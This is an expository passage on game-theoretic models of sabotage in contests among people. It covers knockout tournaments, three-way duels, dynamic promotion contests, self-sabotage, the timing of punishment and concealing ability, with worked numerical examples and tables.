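In a knockout competition, a contestant can also gain by influencing a match between two others, as Münster suggested. In *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, Amegashie and Runkel (2005) work out who would do this in a contest with two semi-finals and a final. Before the semi-finals, each contestant can spend money to help the weaker player in the other match. Amegashie and Runkel call this indirect sabotage because it is meant to eliminate the stronger player. In their model, contestants can't sabotage their current opponents, and the help has no effect in the final.

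Each match is an all-pay auction, in which neither player gets back the effort they spend and the one who spends more always wins. The players differ in how much they value the prize, which has the same effect as a difference in ability. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to Ana, 90 to Ben, 80 to Carl and 70 to a fourth contestant, Dora. In a final between Ana and Ben, Ben will never spend more than 90, so Ana can secure the prize by spending just over 90 and keep almost 10. Her expected payoff is 10 and Ben's is zero. Against Dora, Ana's expected payoff is 30.

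If Ana meets Carl in one semi-final and Ben meets Dora in the other, Amegashie and Runkel find that only Ana sabotages anyone. She spends 2.5 on helping Dora, which gives Dora a 71% chance of beating Ben. Without her help, Ana and Ben would almost certainly meet in the final. This small sum has a large effect because neither Ben nor Dora expects much from reaching the final. Dora would earn nothing there against either opponent. Ben would earn 10 against Carl and nothing against Ana, and since Carl reaches the final only 15% of the time, a place in it is worth about 1.5 to Ben. Ana's help makes winning the semi-final worth 2.5 to Dora.

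Ana's expected payoff rises from 10 to about 14.6, even though her chance of reaching the final falls from near certainty to about 85%. Carl fights harder in their semi-final because he can now hope to meet Dora in the final. Ben would also like an easier final, but he would lose more than he gained by helping Carl enough to matter. So only the strongest contestant sabotages, and she targets the second-strongest.

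This outcome depends on the draw. If Ana meets Ben in one semi-final and Carl meets Dora in the other, nobody sabotages anyone. Ana would rather face Dora than Carl in the final, but so would Ben. Helping Dora would therefore raise the value of a place in the final equally for Ana and Ben. Ben would fight harder for it, and Ana's expected payoff, before deducting what she spent on helping, would remain 10.

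The remaining draw pairs Ana with Dora and Ben with Carl. Amegashie and Runkel could not find an equilibrium for the general case. But they prove that, unless contestants choose their sabotage at random, there is no equilibrium in which nobody sabotages and none in which only Ana does. If an equilibrium exists, Ben or Carl must therefore be sabotaging Ana to help Dora, which makes the strongest contestant the target again. Ben has the most to gain, since he would earn 20 in a final against Dora and nothing against Ana.

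Amegashie and Runkel suggest that something similar may happen in politics. During the Democratic primaries in 2003, media sympathetic to George W. Bush published negative reports about Howard Dean, who might have been a stronger opponent for Bush than the eventual nominee, John Kerry. Amegashie and Runkel acknowledge that Dean may simply have lacked support among Democrats. The example is also less clear than the model, because a party may attack the other side's front-runner for many reasons.

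When contestants can sabotage only their current opponents, the draw alone determines whom they can target. *Nice guys don't always finish last* (2020) models a four-player knockout of this kind, with "hawks" who sabotage whomever they face and "doves" who work but never sabotage.

### Predicted targets

A large contest may have no sabotage at all, because attacking one rival also helps all the others. There are further exceptions in contests with several rounds, where rivals may eliminate an underdog early or give up on a leader who is too far ahead to catch. The predicted targets in the contests described so far are as follows.

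| Conditions | Predicted target |
|---|---|
| At least three contestants, one prize, all equally easy to damage, attacks do not overlap | The strongest rival |
| Attacks on the same victim overlap | The contestant with the highest ability at work relative to ability at sabotage |
| Some contestants are easier to damage | The more vulnerable have the lowest chance of winning, whatever their ability |
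| Only last place carries a loss | The weaker rival |
| Equal prize gaps between ranks | The rival most likely to finish close to the saboteur |
| Teams whose members' efforts are interchangeable and complementary | The less able members |
| Knockout, strongest against third and second against weakest | The second-strongest, sabotaged by the strongest |
| Knockout, strongest against second and third against weakest | Nobody |
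| Many contestants, and even the first unit of sabotage is costly | Possibly nobody |

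## Whether greater strength can leave a contestant worse off

Attracting the most sabotage does not in itself leave a contestant worse off. The strongest contestant may suffer the most damage and still win more often than anyone else. Even a contestant who wins no more often than the others could be better off than them if winning took less effort. Sabotage is a reason to stay out of a contest only if it pushes the payoff from entering below what the contestant could get elsewhere.

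### Three people with pistols

Shubik's truel is the simplest case in which greater strength can hurt a contestant. Shooting carries no penalty and only the last survivor wins, so a player's payoff is their chance of surviving. In the version described earlier, everyone fired at once. The Math Goes Pop blog post *Martin Gardner and the Three Way Duel* (2009) analyzes a version in which the players take turns until one is left. White hits one time in three, Gray two times in three, and Black every time. They fire in that order.

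Gray has to aim at Black, who would otherwise kill Gray on the next turn. Black aims at Gray because White is the easier opponent to face afterwards. White does best to miss on purpose, because if White hit Gray, Black would fire next and could not miss, and if White hit Black, Gray would have the first shot in the duel that followed.

After a deliberate miss, Gray fires at Black and hits with probability 2/3. White then has the first shot in a duel with Gray. White hits at once with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/9 both miss and the duel starts again, so White wins it with probability 1/3 ÷ (1 − 2/9) = 3/7. If Gray misses, Black kills Gray, and White gets a single shot at Black. The chances of surviving are therefore

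White: (2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or 39.7%

Gray: 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or 38.1%

Black: 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or 22.2%

Firing at Black would cut White's chance to 59/189, or 31.2%, and firing at Gray would cut it to 50/189, or 26.5%.

The best shot is the least likely to survive, but this ranking depends heavily on the rules.

| Rule | White (1/3) | Gray (2/3) | Black (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Gray, Black in turn; deliberate misses allowed | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
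| Same order; everyone must fire at a rival | 31.2% | 54.0% | 14.8% |
| Black fires before Gray; deliberate misses allowed | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Chance picks who fires each shot | 29.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |

Ferguson attributes the last rule to Shubik in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*. Under it, White should fire at Black instead of missing on purpose. To survive, Black must hit Gray before either rival hits Black, which has a 1/2 chance, and then beat White, which has a 3/4 chance. That gives Black a 3/8 chance overall, the best of the three. If the hit rates are 80%, 60% and 40%, the best shot survives 30% of the time, the middle one 33% and the worst 37%. So under this rule, the best shot can have the highest or the lowest chance of surviving, depending on how much more accurate they are than their rivals.

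Whether White should miss on purpose also depends on the hit rates. If White hit 20% of the time and Gray only 30%, with Black still perfect, White would win slightly more often by firing at Black (28.5%) than by missing (27.6%). Gray would be weak enough for White to risk a duel in which Gray fires first. Amengual and Toral (2005), in *A Markov chain analysis of truels*, give the general condition.

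They also consider a version in which the three players hold different opinions and a hit converts a rival instead of eliminating them. With success rates of 100%, 80% and 50%, and each shooter picked at random, the strongest player's chance of winning rises from 29% to 39%, the highest of the three. The strongest player's hits now add supporters to their side instead of only removing rivals.

These comparisons are between different players. A stricter test of whether strength hurts a player is to change that player's accuracy while keeping the rivals' accuracy fixed. Suppose one rival hits 60% of the time and the other 40%, and each shooter is chosen at random.

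| Player's own hit rate | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Just below 40% | 45.7% |
| Just above 40% | 28.6% |
| Just below 60% | 37.5% |
| Just above 60% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 35.7% |

Better aim helps a player until it changes whom the rivals fire at. With accuracy just below 40%, the player is not fired at while all three are alive. Just above 40%, the strongest rival fires at the player, and just above 60%, both rivals do. Even a player who never misses is less likely to win than one who is slightly less accurate than the weaker rival. In Ferguson's version, the players choose their accuracy one after another, each seeing the earlier choices. The first chooses 50%, the second 100%, and the third slightly under 50%. Their chances of winning are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, so the least accurate player is the most likely to win. These results require the players to know one another's accuracy.

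Archetti (2011) calls this pattern "survival of the weakest", but it is not the usual outcome in every truel. Amengual and Toral calculated who wins most often when players' hit rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The most accurate players won most often when each shooter was chosen at random, but players who hit about 57% of the time did so when the weakest always fired first. With four players and a random order, the most successful hit rate fell to around 40%, and it moved towards zero as the number of players grew, because everyone else aims at the most accurate player.

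*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) removes differences in accuracy by making every player a perfect shot. Each player most wants to survive, then wants as few opponents as possible to survive, and dislikes one opponent more than the other. If the players fire in turn for more than one round, exactly one survives, and it is the player whom neither opponent dislikes more, if there is such a player. If they fire simultaneously for more than one round, nobody survives. An enforceable agreement not to shoot could save all three, but without enforcement somebody always fires.

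A truel is an imperfect guide to contests for promotion. Strength in a truel is only the power to destroy, while an able vice-president's strength is mainly the ability to produce more. Shooting also takes no effort, so two players with the same chance of winning have the same payoff. When competing takes effort, two contestants can win equally often and still have very different payoffs.

### Equal chances at unequal cost

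In the example based on Münster's model, Ana and Ben are equally able, and everything costs Carl twice as much as it costs them. Sabotage gives each of the three a one-third chance of winning a prize worth 4.5, so each has expected winnings of 1.5. Their payoffs therefore differ only because their costs differ.

| | Ana or Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the chance of winning | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cost of effort | 0.5 | 0.25 |
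| Cost of sabotaging others | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Payoff | 0.875 | 1.19 |
| Payoff if nobody could sabotage | 1.23 | 0.75 |

The possibility of sabotage lowers each able contestant's payoff by about 0.35 and raises Carl's by about 0.44. Ana finds each unit of effort half as burdensome as Carl does, but she puts in twice as much. Since the burden rises with the square of effort, her total burden is twice his, yet she is no more likely to win than he is.

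If Ana cut her effort and sabotage to Carl's levels while the others kept to their plans, her payoff would fall to about 0.79, because Ben and Carl would still do as much damage to her and she would be producing less. If she actually became as weak as Carl and the others knew it, they would redirect their sabotage and her payoff would rise to about 1.02.

Münster's Proposition 4 gives the general condition. Suppose effort x costs a contestant γC(x), where a lower γ means greater ability. When everyone has the same chance of winning, an extra unit of output is worth the same amount to everyone, say v. If each unit of effort produces one unit of output, a contestant works until γC′(x) = v, where C′ is the rate at which C rises. The total cost of effort is then

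γC(x) = v × C(x)/C′(x)

Abler contestants choose a higher x, so if C(x)/C′(x) rises with x, they expend more in total and have a lower payoff. This condition is equivalent to C being log-concave, which Münster also assumes of the distribution of luck. If effort produces output φ(x), with increasing or diminishing returns, the condition becomes C/C′ < κ/κ′, where κ = C′/φ′.

Ability has two opposing effects on a contestant's payoff. It lowers the cost of any given effort, but it also leads the contestant to exert more effort. The second effect is larger when cost is a power of effort, such as x² or x³, so payoff falls with ability. When C(x) = eˣ, the effects cancel out. When cost rises even faster, as with e raised to the power eˣ, abler contestants barely increase their effort and are better off.

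The last two functions are odd because they assign a positive cost to zero effort. If we subtract that cost, the payoff falls with ability in the eˣ case too, and in the steeper case it rises with ability only when effort is above about 0.76. A more natural exception is a hard limit on how much anyone can work. If cost is proportional to x/(1 − x), which grows without bound as effort approaches 1, greater ability lowers the payoff of people working below half their capacity and raises it for those working above half. Able people already working near their limit have little room to work more, so they keep most of the saving from their greater ability.

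Münster shows that better saboteurs also have lower payoffs if the cost of sabotage is log-concave in the same way, because they do more sabotage without winning more often.

Proposition 4 applies only to interior equilibria. Beyond that, the result depends on how many strong contestants there are. If everything costs Carl four times as much as it costs Ana and Ben, they win slightly more often than he does, but they damage each other so much that their payoffs are lower, at about 0.90 against his 1.19. If Ana is instead the only strong contestant and everything costs both her rivals twice as much, her payoff is about 1.13 and theirs is 1.02. When Ana faces only Carl, at his original costs, the possibility of sabotage raises her payoff slightly, from 2.28 to 2.37, and cuts his from 1.40 to 0.86.

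### Who enters the contest

Münster concludes that the ablest may stay out of the contest, which would then certainly select someone less able. This is worse than a contest in which everyone has an equal chance, because an able contestant could still be promoted. But Münster compares payoffs within a contest and does not model the decision to enter, so we still need to work out when the conclusion follows.

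Suppose a firm fills three places in a contest from a large pool of applicants. Half are as able as Ana, and everything costs the other half 1.5 times as much. Anyone can earn 0.95 elsewhere. The two groups are similar enough that sabotage equalises the chances of winning in every mix of contestants. An able entrant can therefore expect 0.875 and a less able one 1.08, so only the less able apply, and one of them wins. Without sabotage, an able entrant could expect at least 1.0 whoever else took part, so the able would apply.

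This argument depends on someone else replacing each able person who stays away. Suppose Ana, Ben and the original Carl are the only possible candidates. If Ana leaves, Ben's payoff rises from 0.875 to 2.37, so he has good reason to stay. Carl could never be the only contestant, because either Ana or Ben would gain by entering against him. Adverse selection, in which the people an organisation most wants stay away, is therefore more plausible for an open recruitment scheme than for a contest among a few known rivals.

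Münster acknowledges that the firm can get everyone to enter by offering a fixed payment for taking part. In the example, 0.075 would be enough to match what the able could earn elsewhere. The firm holds the contest because it can't tell who is able, so it would also have to pay the less able, who would have entered anyway. The payment also wouldn't stop the sabotage. If half the entrants are able, an able person would win half the time, which is no better than drawing lots.

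A larger prize is an even less effective remedy. Entrants' expected winnings grow in proportion to the prize, but their costs grow with its square, because everyone works harder and sabotages more. An able entrant's payoff peaks at 0.90, when the prize is 5.4. If the prize rises to 8, that payoff falls to 0.69, while a less able entrant's rises to 1.35. Changing the prize structure would work better, if it can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants as *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* proposes.

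Whether people enter depends on what they could earn elsewhere as well as on their payoff in the contest. If the alternative were worth only 0.8, everyone would enter, even though the able would do worse than their less able rivals. But able people usually have better alternatives. If those in the example could earn 1.2 elsewhere, they would gain nothing by entering, even with a fixed payment of 0.3.

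The result can also reverse if a contestant is strong because they value the prize more. Münster points out that rivals in lobbying contests often differ in this way. Suppose Carl's costs are the same as Ana's, but winning is worth only 2.25 to him. He chooses the same effort and sabotage as before, because halving the value of the prize affects his choices in the same way as doubling all his costs. The three still have equal chances of winning. But Carl's payoff is now 0.59, compared with 0.875 for Ana and Ben, so if all three could earn 0.7 elsewhere, only Carl would stay out. An observer who saw only how hard the three worked and whom they sabotaged could not tell whether Carl had higher costs or valued the prize less.

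Promotion probably combines both kinds of strength, since someone who would make a good president may also gain more from the job. In the example, however, valuing the prize more does little for contestants who already find work easy. If the prize were worth 5.4 to Ana and Ben and still 4.5 to Carl, whose costs are double theirs, Ana's and Ben's payoffs would rise only from 0.875 to 0.90. They would work harder, but the extra sabotage they attracted would keep each one's chance of winning at one third.

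## How expected sabotage lowers effort

A strong contestant who does enter may still work less than they could, either because sabotage makes their effort less productive or because they are holding back to avoid becoming a target. For example, a salesperson may make fewer calls because colleagues have hidden the customer files and each call now takes twice as long. Another may have all the files but make fewer calls because whoever tops the January rankings will be sabotaged in February.

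### When damage makes work harder

In Münster's model, sabotage destroys finished output. Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004), in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*, assume instead that it raises the victim's cost of working. Three contestants first choose a low or high level of sabotage against each rival. They then see what effort now costs each of them and choose how hard to work. As in a raffle, each contestant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort. In equilibrium,

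effort = 2 × prize spread × (rivals' summed costs − own cost) ÷ (sum of all three costs)²

The prize spread is the winner's prize minus a loser's prize, and each cost is the cost of one unit of effort after sabotage.

Suppose the prize spread is 1 and a unit of effort costs Ana 1 and Ben and Carl 2 each. Ana's effort is 2 × (4 − 1)/25 = 0.24 and the others' is 0.08 each, so she has a 0.6 chance of winning. If sabotage doubles her cost to match theirs, each of the three puts in 2 × (4 − 2)/36 ≈ 0.11 and has a 1/3 chance.

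Ana now spends 0.22 on effort, almost as much as before, but gets less than half as much effort for it. Ben and Carl work harder because they have a better chance of winning, so total effort falls only from 0.40 to 0.33.

By the same formula, a contestant's effort drops to zero once their cost reaches the sum of the two rivals' costs. If sabotage raised Carl's cost from 2 to 3 without changing the others' costs, he would stop working. Ana's effort would also fall slightly, from 0.24 to 0.22, because she would have one fewer rival.

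In the cases that Harbring and colleagues tested in the laboratory, their theory predicts that everyone sabotages both rivals at the high level. Everyone's costs then rise in the same proportion, so everyone works less but nobody's chance of winning changes. If the three contestants' costs doubled to 2, 4 and 4, Ana would still win 60% of the time, but all three would do half as much work.

Sabotage that destroys a fixed share of the victim's output can work like a rise in the victim's costs. If colleagues spoil every second sale, for example, each surviving sale takes twice the work. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) show in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect* that a two-person contest with this kind of damage can be rewritten as a standard contest with a different cost function.

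If sabotage destroys a fixed amount instead, another hour of work still adds as much output as before. In the example based on Münster's model, Ana's effort fell only from 1.08 to 1, and she still worked twice as hard as Carl. Effort can even rise, as in one example in *Nice guys don't always finish last* where the prize is 80. Two doves, who never sabotage, each put in 20 units of effort if they meet in the final. Two hawks each put in 22, because each has to replace the two units that the other destroys.

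This extra work makes the final less worth reaching. Without sabotage, a place in the final would be worth 20 to anyone. With two doves and two hawks, it is worth about 19.1 to a dove and 18.4 to a hawk, who also spends effort on sabotage. The doves therefore compete harder in the semi-finals, and one of them wins the contest 53% of the time.

Teams are another exception. *Sabotage in Team Contests* (2019) describes a contest in which some team members leave the work to others when sabotage is impossible. When sabotage is possible, every member works, and some are not discouraged by it at all.

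### A game in which nobody works

When several contestants meet the same rivals again and everyone can see who is ahead, the leader becomes a bigger target for sabotage. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) shows that contestants may then refuse to work, even when the work is no burden in itself. This does not happen in a knockout final, because both finalists have won a semi-final and neither win makes one more of a target than the other.

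The game has three players and two rounds. In each round, a player can work to move forward one step and can also sabotage one rival to move that rival back one step. Each act of sabotage deducts a small amount from the saboteur's payoff, while work deducts nothing. Players work unless doing so would make them worse off. All three see one another's positions after the first round. Whoever is furthest ahead after the second round wins the prize, and chance decides any tie.

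Suppose the prize is 36, sabotage costs 1, and Ana, Ben and Carl start even. To decide what to do in the first round, they have to work out what each position would be worth in the second. Everyone works in the second round because no sabotage can follow it.

If the three are still level, Ana attacks Ben, Ben attacks Carl and Carl attacks Ana. They finish level, so each has a one-third chance of the prize, worth 12, and pays 1 for sabotage. None of them would gain by holding back. If Ana did not attack Ben, for example, he would finish a step ahead and win.

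If Ana is one step ahead of Ben and Carl, both sabotage her. She moves forward one step and back two, and finishes a step behind them. She can't win whatever she does, so she doesn't sabotage anyone and gets 0. Ben and Carl share the prize and get 17 each.

If she is three steps ahead, two attacks would still leave her one step ahead of both rivals, so neither attacks and she gets the full 36.

| Positions before the second round | Ana | Ben | Carl |
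|---|---|---|---|
| All level | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Ana one step ahead of Ben and Carl | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Ana and Ben one step ahead of Carl | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Ana one step ahead of Ben, who is one ahead of Carl | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Ana one step ahead of Ben, who is two ahead of Carl | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana two steps ahead of Ben and Carl | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Ana three steps ahead of Ben and Carl | 36 | 0 | 0 |

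The third row shows that being behind can be an advantage. Ana and Ben attack each other, and Carl attacks one of them at random. Carl then ties for first place with the one he didn't attack, so he wins half the time, while Ana and Ben each win a quarter of the time.

In the first round, each player can expect 11 if nobody works or sabotages. If Ana alone works, she takes a one-step lead and gets 0. If she sabotages Ben without working, she and Carl lead him by one step, which is worth 8 to her, or 7 after deducting 1 for the sabotage. If she works and also sabotages Ben, she leads Carl by one step, Carl leads Ben by one step, and she gets 10. Resting is therefore her best choice, as it is for Ben and Carl, so in this equilibrium nobody works or sabotages in the first round.

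If sabotage were impossible, all three contestants would work in both rounds and produce six steps in total. With sabotage, their net output is zero, because attacks in the second round destroy three steps and fear of those attacks prevents the other three.

Gürtler and Münster assume that everyone knows everyone else's ability, so players who rest are not hiding their strength. Ishida (2012), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, shows that when ability is hidden, the mere possibility of sabotage can also keep effort below the efficient level.

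### The equilibrium in which everyone works

The same game has another equilibrium, in which all three work in the first round and nobody sabotages until the second. The two equilibria differ in what happens to someone who rests while the others work. If Carl rests, Ana and Ben lead him by a step. According to the table, this is worth 17 to him, more than the 11 he would get by working, so he rests.

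But the table assumes that Ana and Ben attack each other. Suppose instead that Carl attacks Ana, Ana attacks Ben, and Ben picks Ana or Carl at random. Nobody can do better by changing targets, and Carl now gets only 8. If he expects this, he will keep up with the others.

Gürtler and Münster find this equilibrium less plausible because Ben must attack Carl half the time even though Ana is ahead of Carl, which makes sense only if Ben is confident that the other attacks will cancel out her lead. They think contestants are more likely to attack the obvious target, the rival who is ahead. If they always do this, the equilibrium with work breaks down.

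The mathematics does not settle which equilibrium people will coordinate on, so any answer is a judgement. The players have little reason to prefer one, since each gets 11 in either. An employer would care much more, because one equilibrium produces three steps of output and the other produces none. The safer conclusion is that early work will stop if the players all expect one another to attack the leader.

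### More rounds and unequal contestants

Gürtler and Münster obtain a similar result by extending Münster's model to any number of rounds. At least three contestants, who may differ in ability and starting position, choose how much effort and sabotage to use in each round. Both are costly. Luck affects the outcome only once, after the last round.

If the last round's equilibrium is interior, sabotage gives all the contestants the same chance of winning, whoever was ahead before. Earlier rounds also don't affect how much a contestant works or sabotages in the last round, only whom they target. Early work therefore can't improve a contestant's chances or reduce the effort and sabotage they put in later. It would only add to their total effort, so nobody does any. The same reasoning applies to early sabotage and carries back from the second-last round to the first, so contestants neither work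 nor sabotage until the final round.

In the example with a prize of 4.5, suppose Ana enters the last round with a lead of 0.2 units over Ben and Carl. The three then have a total of 1.45 units of output left after sabotage instead of 1.25, and each must keep a third of it for their chances to be equal. Ana therefore suffers 0.133 units more sabotage than she would without the lead, while Ben and Carl each suffer 0.067 less. Each of the three ends up with 0.067 more units of output, so Ana's chance of winning is still one third.

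A lead neither helps nor hurts here, whereas in the two-round game it made Ana lose the prize. The general result is stronger in another way, because it holds in every equilibrium that meets the model's assumptions, so people don't work early in any of them.

But the general result relies on strong assumptions. The last round must have an interior equilibrium after any earlier choices that are not prohibitively costly, which is not true in the example. Once Ana's lead reaches 0.25, Ben and Carl direct all their sabotage at her, so a larger lead improves her chance of winning. If early work costs her as much as late work and her rivals rest, she can build a lead of one unit at a cost of 0.5. This raises her chance of winning to about 0.57 and her payoff, net of the cost of early work, from 0.875 to about 1.3. Resting until the last round is therefore not an equilibrium in this example. The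 general result applies only where a lead too large for the rivals' sabotage to offset would cost more than it is worth.

### When a lead stops being a liability

Gürtler and Münster name four conditions for their result: there is a single prize, there are at least three contestants, no contestant can gain an early lead that rivals cannot overcome, and everyone can see the ranking before the final round.

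The single prize matters because it makes the leader the natural target of sabotage. Jack Welch, a former chief executive of General Electric, favoured contests in which the worst performers lost their jobs. Sabotage in such contests tends to fall on those near the bottom, so early work helps a contestant avoid it. The prize structures that Huang and colleagues recommend could therefore also protect early effort, although their analysis covers only a single round.

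With only two contestants, each works and sabotages in both rounds. In the table, when Carl is too far behind to matter, a one-step lead over Ben is worth 35 to Ana. Her lead is safe because she can guarantee a win by attacking Ben, and he has no one to join him in attacking her.

Rivals who could not see the ranking could not aim at the leader. Suppose Ana works in the first round while Ben and Carl rest, but Ben and Carl believe that all three are still tied. They attack as if nobody were ahead, so only one of them attacks Ana. She finishes a step ahead and gets 35 instead of 0. All three would have this reason to work early, so hiding the ranking restores effort. A leader could make the same gain by hiding a lead that rivals would otherwise see.

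The remaining condition is that nobody can get beyond reach in the first round. In the example, a one-step lead is worth less than no lead, but a two-step lead is worth 17 and a three-step lead 36. A contestant therefore has reason to stay level unless they can get far ahead, in which case they have reason to hurry. Easy and effective sabotage makes staying level more likely to be the better choice, because it puts even contestants with large leads within reach.

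### The dash to get beyond reach

Gürtler and Münster leave open what happens when contestants can get beyond the reach of sabotage, but only with great effort. A small change to their game gives some idea of the answer. Suppose each player can either stand still in the first round or make a strenuous dash that moves them forward three steps. They choose at the same time, and nobody can sabotage until the second round.

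If Ana dashes alone, she gets 36 minus the cost. If two players dash, the third drops out of contention and the two who dashed each get 17 minus the cost. If all three dash, they are level again.

| Cost of the dash | Players who dash | Payoff to each who dashes | Payoff to each who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11 | Three | 11 minus the cost | – |
| 11 to 17 | Two | 17 minus the cost | 0 |
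| 17 to 25 | One | 36 minus the cost | 0 |
| Above 25 | None | – | 11 |

The threat of sabotage can lead contestants to make a burst of effort as well as to stay idle. When the burst is easy, all three contestants make it and nobody gains an advantage, so they would all be better off if it were impossible. When it is moderately difficult, one or two contestants make it and the rest have no chance of winning.

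The dash works only because Ana finishes it before anyone can respond. If she needed several rounds to gain three steps, her rivals would attack her once they saw her one step ahead. Similarly, a research team that can go from level with its rivals to too far ahead to catch with one result has good reason to work for it, while a team that can advance only by small, visible steps has less reason to try, like the players who rest.

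### Attacking the underdog first

In the two-round game, sabotage can fall on the weakest player in the first round, but in the final round it mostly falls on whoever is ahead. Suppose Ana and Ben start one step ahead of Carl. If only one round remained, Carl would do best, with a payoff of 17 against 8 for each of the others. Ana and Ben therefore both want to put him out of contention in the first round. If he doesn't sabotage them, setting him back one more step is enough, and Ana and Ben each get 17 in the second round.

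Gürtler and Münster describe an equilibrium in which all three contestants work in the first round and the two favourites, Ana and Ben, each attack Carl with high probability. This probability is about 95% when the prize is 36 and the cost of sabotage is 1. Carl then loses 1.9 steps to sabotage on average, while Ana and Ben each lose 0.05. Carl occasionally attacks one of them, but his payoff is only about 0.04, compared with about 16 for each of them.

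Starting one step behind thus helps a player when one round remains but leaves him almost no chance of winning when two remain. It also changes how hard people work. When all three players started equal, they rested in the first round because a lead would have made them a target. Here, Ana and Ben can work with little fear of sabotage, because once Carl is out of contention they are in a two-person contest, where a lead helps.

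The early attack on Carl does not fit the general model's prediction that unequal players also wait for the last round. The attack is worthwhile because it removes Carl, but the general model assumes that all contestants remain in contention to the end. Gürtler and Münster could not solve that model once contestants start to drop out, so it is hard to know how common early attacks on underdogs would be in larger or longer contests.

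### Refusing to improve

A contestant can also hold back before the contest begins by passing up training, better equipment or research that would make later work easier. In an interior equilibrium of Münster's model, greater ability usually lowers a contestant's payoff, so an improvement that rivals will notice may not be worth having.

Suppose Carl, whose costs are double those of Ana and Ben, is offered free training that would make him as able as they are. The prize is 4.5, as before. The training would raise his payoff from 0.75 to 1.00 if there were no sabotage, but lower it from 1.19 to 0.875 if there were. In the contest with sabotage, he would still win a third of the time, but he would work twice as hard as he does now and suffer as much sabotage as the others.

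A contestant who would become the only strong one has less reason to refuse the training. If all three start with Carl's original costs, each has a payoff of 1.19. If Ana alone takes the training, her chance of winning rises to 0.42, but her payoff falls slightly, to 1.13. Without sabotage, the same training would raise her payoff from 1.25 to 1.63.

These figures cover only what happens inside the contest. A contestant may want the training anyway because it raises what they could earn elsewhere. Still, a promotion contest that an organisation relies on to encourage people to improve may discourage them instead.

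### Rational self-sabotage

Gürtler and Münster (2013), in *Rational self-sabotage*, find that contestants may go beyond doing nothing to avoid a lead, and may help their rivals or damage their own output in the early rounds. They add the assumption that sabotage hurts its victim emotionally as well as lowering the victim's output. The current leader suffers most from sabotage in the final stage, so each contestant wants somebody else to be the leader.

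In the general model, extra sabotage only cancels the lead that attracted it, so a contestant who cares only about winning would have no reason to give anything up to avoid it. The emotional harm of being attacked matters because it would give a contestant such a reason.

In the example with a prize of 4.5, suppose Ana destroys 0.1 units of her own output before the last round. Her rivals then direct 0.067 units less sabotage at her, and her chance of winning remains one third. If she instead adds 0.1 units to Ben's output, the sabotage against her falls by 0.033 units, half as much. However, helping Ben may be easier and would look better to her employer.

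In the two-round game, players could gain from harming themselves even without the emotional cost. Gürtler and Münster's original rules do not allow self-harm, but suppose each player could pay 1 to move back a step in the first round. If only Ana did so, she would be one step behind two leaders. That position is worth 17, or 16 after the payment, compared with the 11 she gets by staying level. Ben and Carl would reason the same way, so all three would step back and end up level, with 10 each.

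Chowdhury and Gürtler acknowledge that self-sabotage may seem improbable but describe it as rational in special circumstances. It requires a visible ranking, rivals who reliably attack the leader, and a lead too small to be safe. Even then, a contestant usually has easier options, such as resting. Self-sabotage becomes attractive mainly when a contestant already has a lead, or when everyone else is resting too.

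### Punishing saboteurs

The problem would disappear if the organiser could make sabotage expensive enough. In the two-round game, everyone works in both rounds if an act of sabotage costs more than a third of the prize, which is 12 in the example. But an employer may not catch every saboteur or be able to punish everyone it catches.

Klunover (2023), in *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, adds to Gürtler and Münster's game an organiser who can punish only one saboteur, and only in one round. Klunover finds that the organiser should wait for the second round, even if it could punish more than one player in the first. The practical advice is to overlook sabotage by people early in their careers and punish it when they are close to promotion.

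The two-round game helps explain why late punishment can encourage early work. Ana rests in the first round because she expects two attacks in the second. Suppose the threat of punishment stops Carl from attacking anyone. If Ana takes a one-step lead, only Ben attacks her, which brings her back level. She can then attack one of the others and share first place with the remaining rival. Her lead is now worth 17, which is more than the 0 it was worth in the original game and the 11 she got there by resting.

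Waiting to punish sabotage has a drawback when contestants start out unequal, because the favourites try to eliminate the underdog in the first round. An employer who ignores that sabotage may lose people who start slowly but would have done well later. Klunover's advice therefore suits an organiser with very limited power to punish. An organiser who could punish sabotage in both rounds could protect both early effort and the contestants who are behind.

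Organisers do not always want to restore effort. Chowdhury and Gürtler give the example of employees who compete for promotion by flattering or bribing their boss. If colleagues sabotage whoever does this most, people may do less of it, and the firm loses nothing of value. The same applies to lobbying, where the contestants' effort mainly decides who gets an existing benefit. Sabotage discourages this wasteful effort, although it also uses up resources itself.

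## How and when the strong conceal their ability

The contestants described so far have mostly known one another's abilities, so a strong one could avoid attack only by doing less or staying away. But rivals often have to judge ability from results, and then a strong contestant may be able to pass for an ordinary one.

### How good results give ability away

Ishida models two employees who compete in two periods, with a prize for the winner of each. Each employee is either able or weak, and neither knows which the other is. In each period, they can work, rest or sabotage, and sabotage cancels the rival's work. After the first period, each sees how much the other produced. The employer sees only who won, which depends partly on luck.

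The following outputs satisfy Ishida's assumptions.

| | Works undisturbed | Rests, or works and suffers sabotage | Rests and suffers sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able employee | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Weak employee | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose Carl is weak and Ana is working. If she is able, he finishes 5 units behind if he rests, 3 if he works and 2 if he sabotages her. If she is weak, he finishes 2 units behind if he rests, and he can close the gap by either working or sabotaging her. Working is less burdensome for him than sabotage, so in that case he works.

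Suppose a lead of 2 units wins 70% of the time, a lead of 3 wins 79% and a lead of 5 wins 95%. Work costs 10, sabotage costs 12 and the prize for the second period is 80.

| Carl's choice in the second period | Chance against an able Ana | Payoff | Chance against a weak Ana | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 5% | 4 | 30% | 24 |
| Work | 21% | 6.8 | 50% | 30 |
| Sabotage | 30% | 12 | 50% | 28 |

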